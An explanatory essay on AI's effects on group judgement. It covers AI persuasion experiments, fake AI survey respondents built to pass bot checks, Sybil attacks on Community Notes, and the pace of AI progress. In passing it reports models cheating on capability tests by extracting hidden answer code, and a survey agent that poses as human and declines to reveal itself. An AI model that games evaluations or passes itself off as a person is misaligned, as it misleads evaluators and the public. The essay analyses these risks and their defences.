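Besides giving a verdict, an assistant can keep arguing until someone agrees. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. AI shifted ratings by an average of about 12.9 percentage points across these experiments, compared with a neutral chat. The table gives the change measured the same way, and its last column gives AI's lead over each group.

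| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's additional change |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some came back for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. AI led the debaters by 6.0 points in the experiment before the coaching and by 4.1 in the one after it. AI also raised more money for charity than canvassers did. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, participants gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus after talking to AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

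The AI's persuasive advantage over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It wrote about 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to message lengths and response times like the debaters', its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was only about as persuasive as the average coached debater. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

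People tended to be more persuaded when the other side made more claims, whether or not the claims were accurate. They were also bad at spotting false claims. Their sense that the other side had made things up barely correlated with the share of its claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

The researchers had told the AI to persuade people, so the results show how much an operator could change people's views on purpose. They are not evidence that an ordinary assistant changes views this much by accident.

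### From one listener to a group

These results apply most directly to groups whose members each consult the AI in private, because each conversation is then much like those in the experiments. In a meeting, the assistant shares the time with colleagues, who can interrupt or disagree. An assistant that gets one short turn like everyone else is closer to the slowed-down version.

But a group can also magnify small differences in persuasion. Among people who started out opposed to a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various human persuaders. Suppose these rates applied to a committee whose opponents each have a private conversation and change their minds independently:

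| Starting position | Chance of a majority in favour after AI | After human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Three against, two in favour | 86% | 56–71% |
| Five against | 46% | 9–22% |

AI makes the largest relative difference when everyone starts out opposed. These figures are only an illustration. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, and real colleagues would talk to one another before voting.

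Those conversations could push the result either way. A member who knows the subject could correct a false claim, but a member the AI had already convinced might persuade others. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) tested a version of this with 480 people in Japan. One AI encouraged healthy eating, and in most chats a second AI joined as a fellow listener. People changed their attitudes more when the second AI agreed and less when it held out. This suggests that a visible dissenter can protect a group, but each chat had only one human, and people may react differently to a human colleague's dissent.

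When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring for a group that votes right after consulting an assistant, because the decision stays in place after members' opinions have shifted back.

### Which defences would help?

Some designers try to prevent flattery through the assistant's instructions. The assistant in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) must not praise or criticise the user's position, argue for or against the policy, or invent counterarguments just to challenge the user. Such instructions could make the shopkeeper's conversation more neutral, but they offer little protection against an operator, who can change them, or an attacker who rewrites the output.

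A committee can test for a biased operator by asking the assistant to make the best case for the closure and then the best case against it, ideally from separate accounts. If one case is much weaker, the committee can repeat the test with a different supplier's model to see whether the weakness comes from the evidence or the assistant. The comparison is less conclusive if both models share a slant.

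Checking the assistant's claims helps regardless of why some are false. Fan and colleagues propose software that looks up every figure and citation in an explanation and labels those it can't verify, though they haven't tested this. Checking by hand would be difficult. At two minutes per claim, the 37 claims from one conversation would take over an hour to check, while 12 would take 24 minutes. Limiting the assistant to a few claims would therefore make it easier to check as well as less persuasive.

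The committee could also make up for the lack of feedback by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. This would expose an assistant that is often wrong, and the members could use the same questions to learn which members to trust. The test would not catch an assistant that lies only about the street closure. For that decision, the members could write down their views before consulting the assistant and wait before voting. The persuasion study measured attitudes right after the conversation and again months later, so it is unclear whether a week would be long enough.

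## Fake participants and fabricated agreement

An outsider can pose as many members of a group and change its decision without tampering with its assistant. In the consultation about the shopping street, the property developer posted 300 comments under invented names. If 2,000 real residents had opposed his plan by 1,100 to 900, the fake comments would have turned that into a majority of 1,200 to 1,100 in favour.

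### One person, many identities

In a Sybil attack, one actor takes part in a system under many false identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) described this in networks of computers that store files or do calculations for one another. Such networks give the same job to several machines in case one is faulty. This precaution fails if all the machines secretly belong to one person.

Douceur considers three ways to establish that two strangers are separate participants: a trusted authority can confirm it, someone can test them, or others can vouch for them. He proves that testing and vouching work only under conditions that large networks are unlikely to meet.

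A test must be a task that one computer can't do for two identities at once, such as solving a puzzle that takes up all its capacity. Suppose the city sends every account a puzzle that keeps a cheap phone busy for one minute. If all the accounts must solve their puzzles during the same minute, a developer with a computer 50 times as fast can pass as 50 residents. If people can register whenever they like, he can solve puzzles one after another and have 72,000 accounts in a day. Vouching has a similar weakness. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, a developer with three accounts can let in as many more as he wants.

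Douceur concludes that a large system needs some authority to certify identities, although that authority may not be obvious. A website that allows one account per phone number, for example, relies on phone companies to make numbers hard to collect. Douceur warns that a system can become insecure when an authority it relies on changes for unrelated reasons.

Before language models, the work of writing comments helped limit how many fake participants someone could add to a public consultation. At ten minutes each, 300 comments that didn't all sound alike would have taken 50 hours. A language model can write them in minutes and give each invented resident a consistent job, street and standard of spelling. The developer still has to obtain the accounts, which now make up most of the cost.

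### What is known about AI swarms

In the *Science* article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, including Audrey Tang, describe a more capable version of this attack. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

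The events it documents are more limited. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the articles are meant for the programs that collect training data for language models. None of this is a swarm as they define it. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a co-author, said in *AI swarms could hijack democracy*, a University of British Columbia article about the paper, that full-scale swarms remained theoretical.

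Schroeder and colleagues forecast that one operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations in wording, and embed the personas in different communities for months. The personas could create a synthetic consensus, the appearance of broad agreement produced by coordinated or false participants. People judge what is normal partly by what their peers seem to think, so posts expressing a view may persuade them more if they appear to come from several unconnected communities than if the same number come from one. Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms rank posts and how much the platforms earn from them.

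Past campaigns give reasons both to take the forecast seriously and to doubt it. During the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute some of the operation's limits to human labour being expensive and slow, and AI could make the work cheaper and faster. But a swarm would still have to reach people who don't already agree with its posts, and it is unclear how well it could do that.

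A swarm could do damage even if someone exposed it. Once residents know that some comments on the street closure are fake, they may dismiss real neighbours as bots, and the developer can encourage that suspicion.

### Artificial survey respondents

A survey is an easier target than a discussion because a fake respondent only has to fill in a form. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a fake respondent built with OpenAI's o4-mini model. For each survey, the program received an invented age, income, education and home state. It kept a record of its earlier answers, moved the mouse as a person would, and typed letter by letter with occasional typos.

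Westwood tested the AI 300 times on each of 20 questions that researchers use to catch bots and inattentive people. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts. When asked to do things that would have revealed it as an AI, such as reciting the US Constitution, it refused 97.7 per cent of the time.

A short instruction biased the program's answers. Support for the Republican candidate in the 2028 presidential election was 38 per cent with no such instruction, 97 per cent when Westwood told the program to favour Republicans, and 1 per cent when he told it to favour Democrats. The respondents still reported the party membership he had assigned them, so a pollster who checked the balance of parties would not have noticed the bias.

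Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. He calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. For comparison, a lead of one percentage point among 1,599 people is only 16 people. Averaging several polls offers only limited protection. In his simulation of ten polls, adding fewer than 30 fake respondents to each of five was enough to make a narrow overall lead look like a tie.

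These calculations assume that the fakes get into the poll. Westwood notes that a manipulator would have to create accounts on a survey panel and that the panel would have to select those accounts. He considers panels that anyone can join the most vulnerable. Polls that contact people at randomly chosen phone numbers or addresses are probably immune.

Other researchers have tried to estimate how many survey respondents are already AI agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that caught many agents and few people. All of the commercial agents with simple instructions failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4 per cent of the people. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 per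 cent on Prolific, which was not significantly different from the in-person rate, to 41 per cent on a version of Mechanical Turk. Some of the online failures may have come from people who pasted in text.

Zhang and colleagues also asked experts to build agents that could evade the tests. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. They never caught the seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that many such agents are going undetected.

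At $6.23 each, fake respondents cost enough that there is good reason to expect few of them among people who answer surveys for money. The price is less of a barrier to political manipulation, since 52 of them would cost $324, which is very little for changing the apparent leader in a national poll. The manipulator would still need 52 accounts and advance knowledge of the tests, so continually changing the tests, as Zhang and colleagues advise, protects polls more than the running cost does.

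Researchers disagree about the size of the problem. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in a reply that the journal *PNAS* rejected, argue that Westwood and others overstate their case and confuse different risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that an AI had probably written, compared with about 16 per cent of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study, built the detection tool and employs one of the reply's authors. But *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 45 per cent of participants recruited through Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open question.

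These figures conflict less than they appear to because they measure different uses of AI. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer into a survey is still one person, though the answer may repeat errors found in the answers of others who consulted the same model. An agent that completes the whole survey may be one of 50 run by the same operator. Zhang and colleagues designed their tests for agents and say the tests may miss people who get help with their own answers. Pollsters need to know how common both uses are, but only the figure for agents measures the risk of a Sybil attack.

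Researchers seem to detect AI respondents more successfully from how they behave than from what they write. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors did little better than chance against agents imitating a whole person, but that these agents left traces in their pattern of answers. Typing was the most effective single test in Zhang and colleagues' study. In the experiments in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), agents that controlled a web browser often admitted to being AI when asked. Asking helps against ordinary agents, but Westwood's program always answered as a human when he asked it directly.

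### How Community Notes measures agreement

A platform that can't tell whether its participants are real can at least avoid simply counting them. Community Notes uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that rewards support from people who usually disagree. When someone proposes a note that corrects a post on X, other contributors rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula for the rating that the algorithm predicts from user u for note n:

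predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, iᵤ is the rater's tendency to be generous or harsh, and iₙ is the note's quality. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, by the note's viewpoint, fₙ. It is positive when the two have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, so it accounts for the part of a rating that comes from the rater sharing or opposing the note's viewpoint. On X, the viewpoint is a single number that usually corresponds to political orientation. X displays a note if its quality is above about 0.40 and it passes further checks.

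The algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints and notes' quality from the ratings alone. It chooses the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, point out that the penalty on quality is five times as high as the penalty on viewpoint. So if viewpoint can explain a note's support, the algorithm gives little credit to quality.

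A small example shows why one-sided support doesn't raise the quality score. Suppose every rater's viewpoint is either −1 or +1, no rater is especially generous or harsh, and μ is 0.17, roughly its value on X. If we plot one note's ratings against the raters' viewpoints, the formula gives a straight line. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero, minus 0.17, is the note's quality.

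| Who rated the note, and how | Rated helpful | Quality | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at +1 say helpful, 100 at −1 say not helpful | 50% | 0.33 | No |
| 900 at +1 say helpful, 100 at −1 say not helpful | 90% | 0.33 | No |
| 80 of 100 at +1 and 80 of 100 at −1 say helpful | 80% | 0.63 | Yes |

The extra 800 supporters in the second row don't change the fitted line, because the average rating at +1 was already 1 and the average at −1 is still 0. The third note has a smaller share of favourable ratings than the second but passes because both sides like it. These figures leave out the penalty, which would lower all three a little without changing which notes pass.

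If only the people at +1 rate a note, and they all find it helpful, many lines fit equally well. The penalty then determines which line is chosen. That line attributes most of the support to viewpoint and gives the note a quality of about 0.14, however many people vote. Less of the support is attributed to viewpoint when the raters' viewpoints are closer to zero.

One-sided opposition does lower the score, so a rule that requires both sides to agree gives each side something close to a veto. Suppose an influencer asks his followers to vote down the third note, and 200 of them, all at +1, do so. Support at +1 falls from 80 per cent to 27 per cent, and the note's quality drops to 0.36, so the note disappears.

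### When both sides belong to the same person

Selvam and colleagues examine a weakness that arises because the algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint from past votes. If one actor controls several accounts whose voting histories put them on opposite sides, the accounts can all support the same note, and the formula cannot distinguish this from agreement between real opponents. The attacker does not need to break into anything or exploit a programming error.

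Selvam and colleagues measured how many added ratings it would take to lift recent notes above the threshold. They ran the core of the algorithm on X's public data from January 2025 rather than testing the live system. The table shows the percentage of notes that needed fewer than ten added ratings, depending on how extreme the false accounts' viewpoints could be.

| Quality before the attack | Viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
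|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (everything under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's abstract gives 10.7 per cent, but 7.0 per cent has better support. In a simulation, 100 false accounts reached viewpoints between −0.4 and 0.4. The higher figure depends on a wider range, which exists among real users, but nobody has shown that false accounts can fill it. Either way, the attack is much easier on notes that are already close to passing. A low score doesn't mean that a note is false, since some accurate notes fail to win support from both sides.

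The analysis also found a flaw that does not depend on false accounts. When a note's raters are all on one side, a "not helpful" vote from someone even further out on that side can tilt the line and raise its height at zero, which increases the quality score of a note the voter meant to reject.

To estimate the cost of an attack on one note, Selvam and colleagues assume ten ratings from ten accounts. Each account needs a phone number, at about $3 a month, and each vote takes about 5 cents' worth of someone's time. The total is

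10 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50.

Almost all of the attack's cost is the accounts. If the platform counted only a random 1 per cent of raters, the attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to get ten into the sample, and the accounts would cost $3,000 instead of $30. That might deter a prankster, but a political campaign could easily afford it.

Reusing the accounts makes each attack cheaper. Ten accounts that attacked 100 notes in a month would cost $30 for the phone numbers and $50 for the votes, or 80 cents per note. To guard against reuse, X looks for accounts that vote together suspiciously often and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. It also requires at least four favourable ratings from each side, but accounts placed on both sides can supply most of these.

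The simulation leaves out these safeguards, so its percentages describe the core formula, not X's full system. It also leaves out other people's reactions. A bad note that appears under a popular post attracts new raters, who may vote it down again. But the researchers used a simple search to choose which ratings to add, and a better search might succeed with fewer.

Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and a fifth was an intern there. Their access helped them deploy a defence in the live system, and they deserve credit for publishing a weakness in their own product. But they also have an interest in readers believing the defence works. The hundredfold increase comes from their cost model, and outsiders have not yet tested the live defence by attacking it.

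### Voting accurate notes down

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied the opposite attack, in which people suppress helpful notes. They ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes from 10,750 raters. Because they used a simulation, they knew how helpful each note really was, which can't be determined from X's own data.

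Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm typically failed to publish 40 per cent or more of the helpful notes when ratings were as sparse as they are on X. In a small test where 2,000 people each rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3 per cent of the helpful ones.

The researchers then added "bad raters", who voted against notes they could see were helpful. When these made up about 12 per cent of raters and voted down every helpful note, the system published no helpful notes. When they targeted only one side's notes, it took about 20 per cent to suppress all of that side's helpful notes, and the other side's were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate one side's notes, as few as 5 per cent could suppress nine-tenths of the targeted notes.

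X has a filter meant to remove such people. It excludes raters when fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's final decisions. This works while bad raters are rare, but once there are enough of them to change the decisions, their ratings match those decisions and the filter no longer excludes them.

An attacker who targets a few dozen notes needs far fewer accounts to reach these percentages than one who wants to disrupt the whole system, because a note's score depends mainly on the people who rated it. X's data from June 2025 includes about 1.15 million raters, and 5 per cent of them is more than 57,000. But the average note in the data had about 71 ratings, so five accounts that voted on it would make up about 7 per cent of its raters.

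The online publication Indicator found what may be a real case. During the 2024 election campaign in Britain, five accounts seem to have worked together to protect 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. They voted down 97 per cent of the corrective notes on those posts and wrote notes, sometimes with identical wording, saying no correction was needed. An unusually high proportion of the corrections lost their helpful status. Indicator doesn't know who was behind the accounts and says their arguments were sometimes right.

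It is harder to establish that the five accounts caused the notes to disappear, because notes often disappear. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2 per cent of the 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later lost their helpful status. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on political posts or on posts by verified users with many followers, and a prime minister's campaign posts belong to both groups. A fair test would compare the 84 posts with similar posts that the five accounts left alone.

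Chuai and colleagues also found that when a note appeared, the number of ratings immediately jumped by 39 per cent on average, and by about 90 per cent for notes that later disappeared. People whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed with the writer became more negative. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the second group's ratings from after the note appeared, the estimated quality rose more for notes that had disappeared than for those that had stayed up.

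Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear mainly because of polarised or strategic voting and less because of their quality. The rerun only weakly supports this, because removing the most critical raters tends to raise any note's score. Some of those raters may have spotted real mistakes, and the system exists to give them a say. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate personal bias and ordinary disagreement from coordinated manipulation. The 30.2 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much manipulation takes place.

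### Checking that participants are people

The most direct defence against false identities is proof of personhood, a check that each account belongs to a real person who has no other account. It provides the authority that Douceur thought necessary. Ideally, the check would not reveal who the person is, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves once and then post anonymously.

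They also warn that this would not solve the whole problem. Millions of people online have no identity documents, fingerprints and face scans create privacy risks, and thieves can take over verified accounts. Requiring everyone to use their real name would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Even a perfect check would stop only some attacks. It would expose the developer's 300 invented residents but accept the influencer's 200 real followers, as well as people who verify themselves and then let an AI agent run the account.

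Stricter checks also burden honest people. If an account cost $30 to verify instead of $3, ten false accounts would cost an attacker $300, but every volunteer would have to pay $30 too. Many volunteers would leave, and the attacker would then need fewer false accounts to make up a given share of the raters.

### Asking a random sample

Random sampling makes an attack more expensive without charging volunteers anything. But X can't simply sample 1 per cent of the ratings it already has, because the average note would then have less than one rating. Contributors can still rate whatever they like, and X also asks some of them to rate particular notes and calculates a second score from their answers. If this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, X doesn't display the note.

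Selvam and colleagues say that this doesn't slow the system down, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. With 25 requested ratings, the share of people who find a note helpful has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. The platform then has to tolerate large differences between the two scores, block some good notes, or wait for more ratings. Waiting means that fewer readers see the note. Truong and colleagues cite research that found helpful notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, by which time most people who will see a post have already seen it.

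Sampling also can't reduce the attacker's share of the pool. If 20 per cent of contributors are fake, about 20 per cent of the sample will be too. Sampling works best when it draws from a list that the attacker can't easily add names to, which is why Westwood trusts polls based on addresses. The city could write to 400 randomly chosen households to ask about the closure, and the developer's 300 accounts would have no influence on the result. This would take weeks and leave out people with no fixed address, and residents who cared strongly might not receive a letter. The city could therefore keep the open comments as a source of arguments and use the letters to measure support.

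### Looking for accounts that vote together

A platform can also search for coordination directly. X removes some ratings from accounts that vote together too often, or checks how much a note's score changes without those ratings. Accounts that pose as opponents on most notes but unite on a few leave a pattern that becomes clearer each time they are reused, while a group that attacks only once leaves almost nothing to detect.

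Fake participants are hard to detect mainly because honest people also act together. Residents of the same street may all oppose a proposal on the same evening because a neighbour knocked on their doors. A detector strict enough to catch a careful attacker would also discard these residents' votes. A platform could reduce the harm by telling people when it has discounted their votes and letting them appeal, but this would also show attackers how it detected them.

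Truong and colleagues suggest monitoring which notes get published as well as who votes. In their simulations, a coordinated group cut the share of targeted notes that the system published from about 20 per cent to 1 per cent. A sudden fall in the share published from one side could therefore be a warning. But the platform has to know which side each note belongs to, and its estimates of this become less accurate during an attack. Truong and colleagues also worry that AI-written notes could make the system easier to manipulate.

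X publishes its scoring code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. Attackers can use both to plan, and Selvam and colleagues accept that X can't make planning much harder without giving up some of this openness. But all three academic studies of Community Notes described here depended on the published material. Meta and TikTok have adopted similar systems without giving researchers the same access, according to Truong and colleagues, so outsiders can't study them in the same way. Keeping the ratings private for longer would make planning harder, but it would also delay the discovery of groups like the five British accounts. In an election campaign, a delay of a few weeks could mean finding them after the vote.

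## Whether group judgement can keep pace with AI development

Finding fake participants takes time, and so does almost everything else that makes a group's judgement worth having. A city can usually wait another month before closing a shopping street, because the street will still be much the same, but AI systems may change before a group finishes deliberating about them.

### Three kinds of scaling

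"Scaling" a human–AI group can mean adding participants, using more capable AI, or reaching decisions faster. Achieving one of these may not help with the others, and can make them harder. Adding residents to the street consultation, for example, brings knowledge and legitimacy but doesn't make the decision faster. If the consultation grows from 200 residents to 2,000 and each writes 100 words, reading every comment at 250 words a minute takes more than 13 hours instead of 80 minutes. Discussion scales better because 200 groups of ten can talk during the same hour, but somebody then has to combine 200 sets of conclusions.

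The pessimistic argument about AI development is mainly about speed. It has four premises:

1. The facts and options in AI development change within months.
2. Group judgement takes a minimum amount of time, because organisers have to recruit people, who then have to read and discuss.
3. A judgement that arrives after the choice has no effect.
4. Nobody can save that time without giving up either human judgement or resistance to manipulation.

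If all four premises are true, a group's careful judgement comes too late to guide AI development, and a quick one either isn't really the group's own or is easy to manipulate. The fourth premise needs separate treatment because it depends on how well particular drafting and mediating tools work, and the other three can be tested without it.

### How fast the facts change

The best-known measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system can complete. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI system's chance of success from the length of the task. The system's "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier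 AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how hard the tasks are, in human working time, not how long the AI works on them.

If the horizon starts at L₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

L = L₀ · 2^(t/d).

METR originally estimated that AI time horizons double every seven months, according to the forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party summary, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. For cybersecurity tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months in February 2026, down from eight months the previous November, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The February figure is for tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, with a limit on how much text it can process, according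 to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over nine months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.2 times |
| METR, original estimate | 7 months | 2.4 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 3.8 times |
| METR, since 2023 (Metavert) | 4.2 months | 4.4 times |

If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every four months, it grows 4.8 times during a nine-month deliberation. Suppose a citizens' assembly starts when the systems can handle four-hour tasks, and recommends that AI should work unsupervised only on tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. At the start, this rule would forbid little that the systems can do reliably. By the end, the systems can handle 19-hour tasks, and the rule would seriously restrict their use. The members might still want it, but they will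 have spent most of their time discussing it when it would have restricted much less.

These figures are less precise than they look. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which equals almost 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The uncertainty about this one model was therefore larger than the change during the whole assembly. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

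Some models also cheat in tests. METR's (2026) result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators treated its attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that had counted as successes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

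The tasks may also not resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses that software scores them automatically and that none involves dealing with other agents, which METR itself thought would probably make tasks harder. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI to argue that the length of real research tasks AI can do grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. The forum post also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, takes up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing.

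Other evidence suggests that progress has sped up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's examination of internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain. At twice the earlier speed, AI would progress as much during a nine-month assembly as it previously would have during an 18-month one.

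Readers cannot verify much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also notes that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement.

The claim that facts change within months is therefore well supported for software and cybersecurity, where task length more than doubles in nine months even on the slowest estimate. It is less well supported for work that is harder to score. Many of the facts a public assembly cares about, such as who loses their job or who profits, need not change at the same rate.

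### How long careful judgement takes

Nine months is a realistic length for a large assembly. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, a group of 150 randomly chosen people, first met in October 2019 and voted on its proposals in June 2020, after the pandemic had delayed its final session. It held only seven weekend sessions, so a similar assembly could finish in two months if it met every weekend. But that would be harder for members with children or weekend jobs, and would leave members less time to question experts or change their minds.

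In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue that AI developers can make changes in days that would take an organisation months, while new laws, skills and habits take weeks to years. They don't measure these durations. The best measurements of people trying to keep up with AI come from software companies, where programmers submit changes as "pull requests" that colleagues can review before the changes enter the shared code.

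*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should help each engineer double the number of pull requests merged. The company reached the target after ten months, by which time AI was writing about 90 per cent of pull requests. The total number of pull requests was then 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

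| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, even though the percentage reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number that a person reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number that received written comments rose from 39 to about 65, which was only slightly faster than the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

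The company's code did not obviously get worse. Developers merged AI-written changes at the same rate as other changes, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Perhaps people had been reviewing many changes that didn't need it. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and it is only one company, so it may not be typical.

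Other studies support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who had adopted it didn't report less difficulty keeping up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so it may have come from a few people who submit a lot of code.

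Careful judgement therefore does take a minimum amount of time, but a group can make decisions without it. The software company let people look closely at a smaller share of the work instead of waiting for its reviewers. An AI developer that had promised to consult a public panel could similarly ask the panel to approve ten releases in the time it used to spend on one.

### What a late judgement can still change

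Many choices about AI recur, so a group that decides too late for some of them can still influence later ones, though the delay is serious. Suppose a company releases a new model every four months, and an assembly takes nine months to decide what tests a model should pass. The decision comes too late for the releases in months four and eight, but the company can still apply it to the release in month twelve.

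Some choices can't be undone. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. Other changes gradually become hard to reverse. Trivedi and colleagues describe a scenario in which radiologists rely on AI until they lose the skill of reading scans unaided. A public decision to require an independent human reading of every scan would then be of little use for years.

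People can also decide in advance by agreeing on a rule such as "if AI can do this, the company must do that". Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set itself such a rule. The company plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development, by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI hadn't sped up its research that much.

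METR's later finding shows why such rules are hard to apply. Its best estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, and its range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to either side. The review took 85 days from start to publication, and task length grows by 58 per cent in 85 days if it doubles every 129. Rodriguez adds that as new generations of models arrive faster, there is less time to verify each one before it helps to build the next.

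A threshold based on task length would have similar problems. Suppose a rule takes effect when a model's horizon reaches 24 hours, and the interval for the newest model is 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the company could be nine months away from the threshold, or it could have crossed it six months ago. The people who write the rule can settle this beforehand, for example by having it take effect as soon as the top of the interval passes 24 hours. The precautions would sometimes start too early, but the company couldn't use uncertainty as a reason to continue without them.

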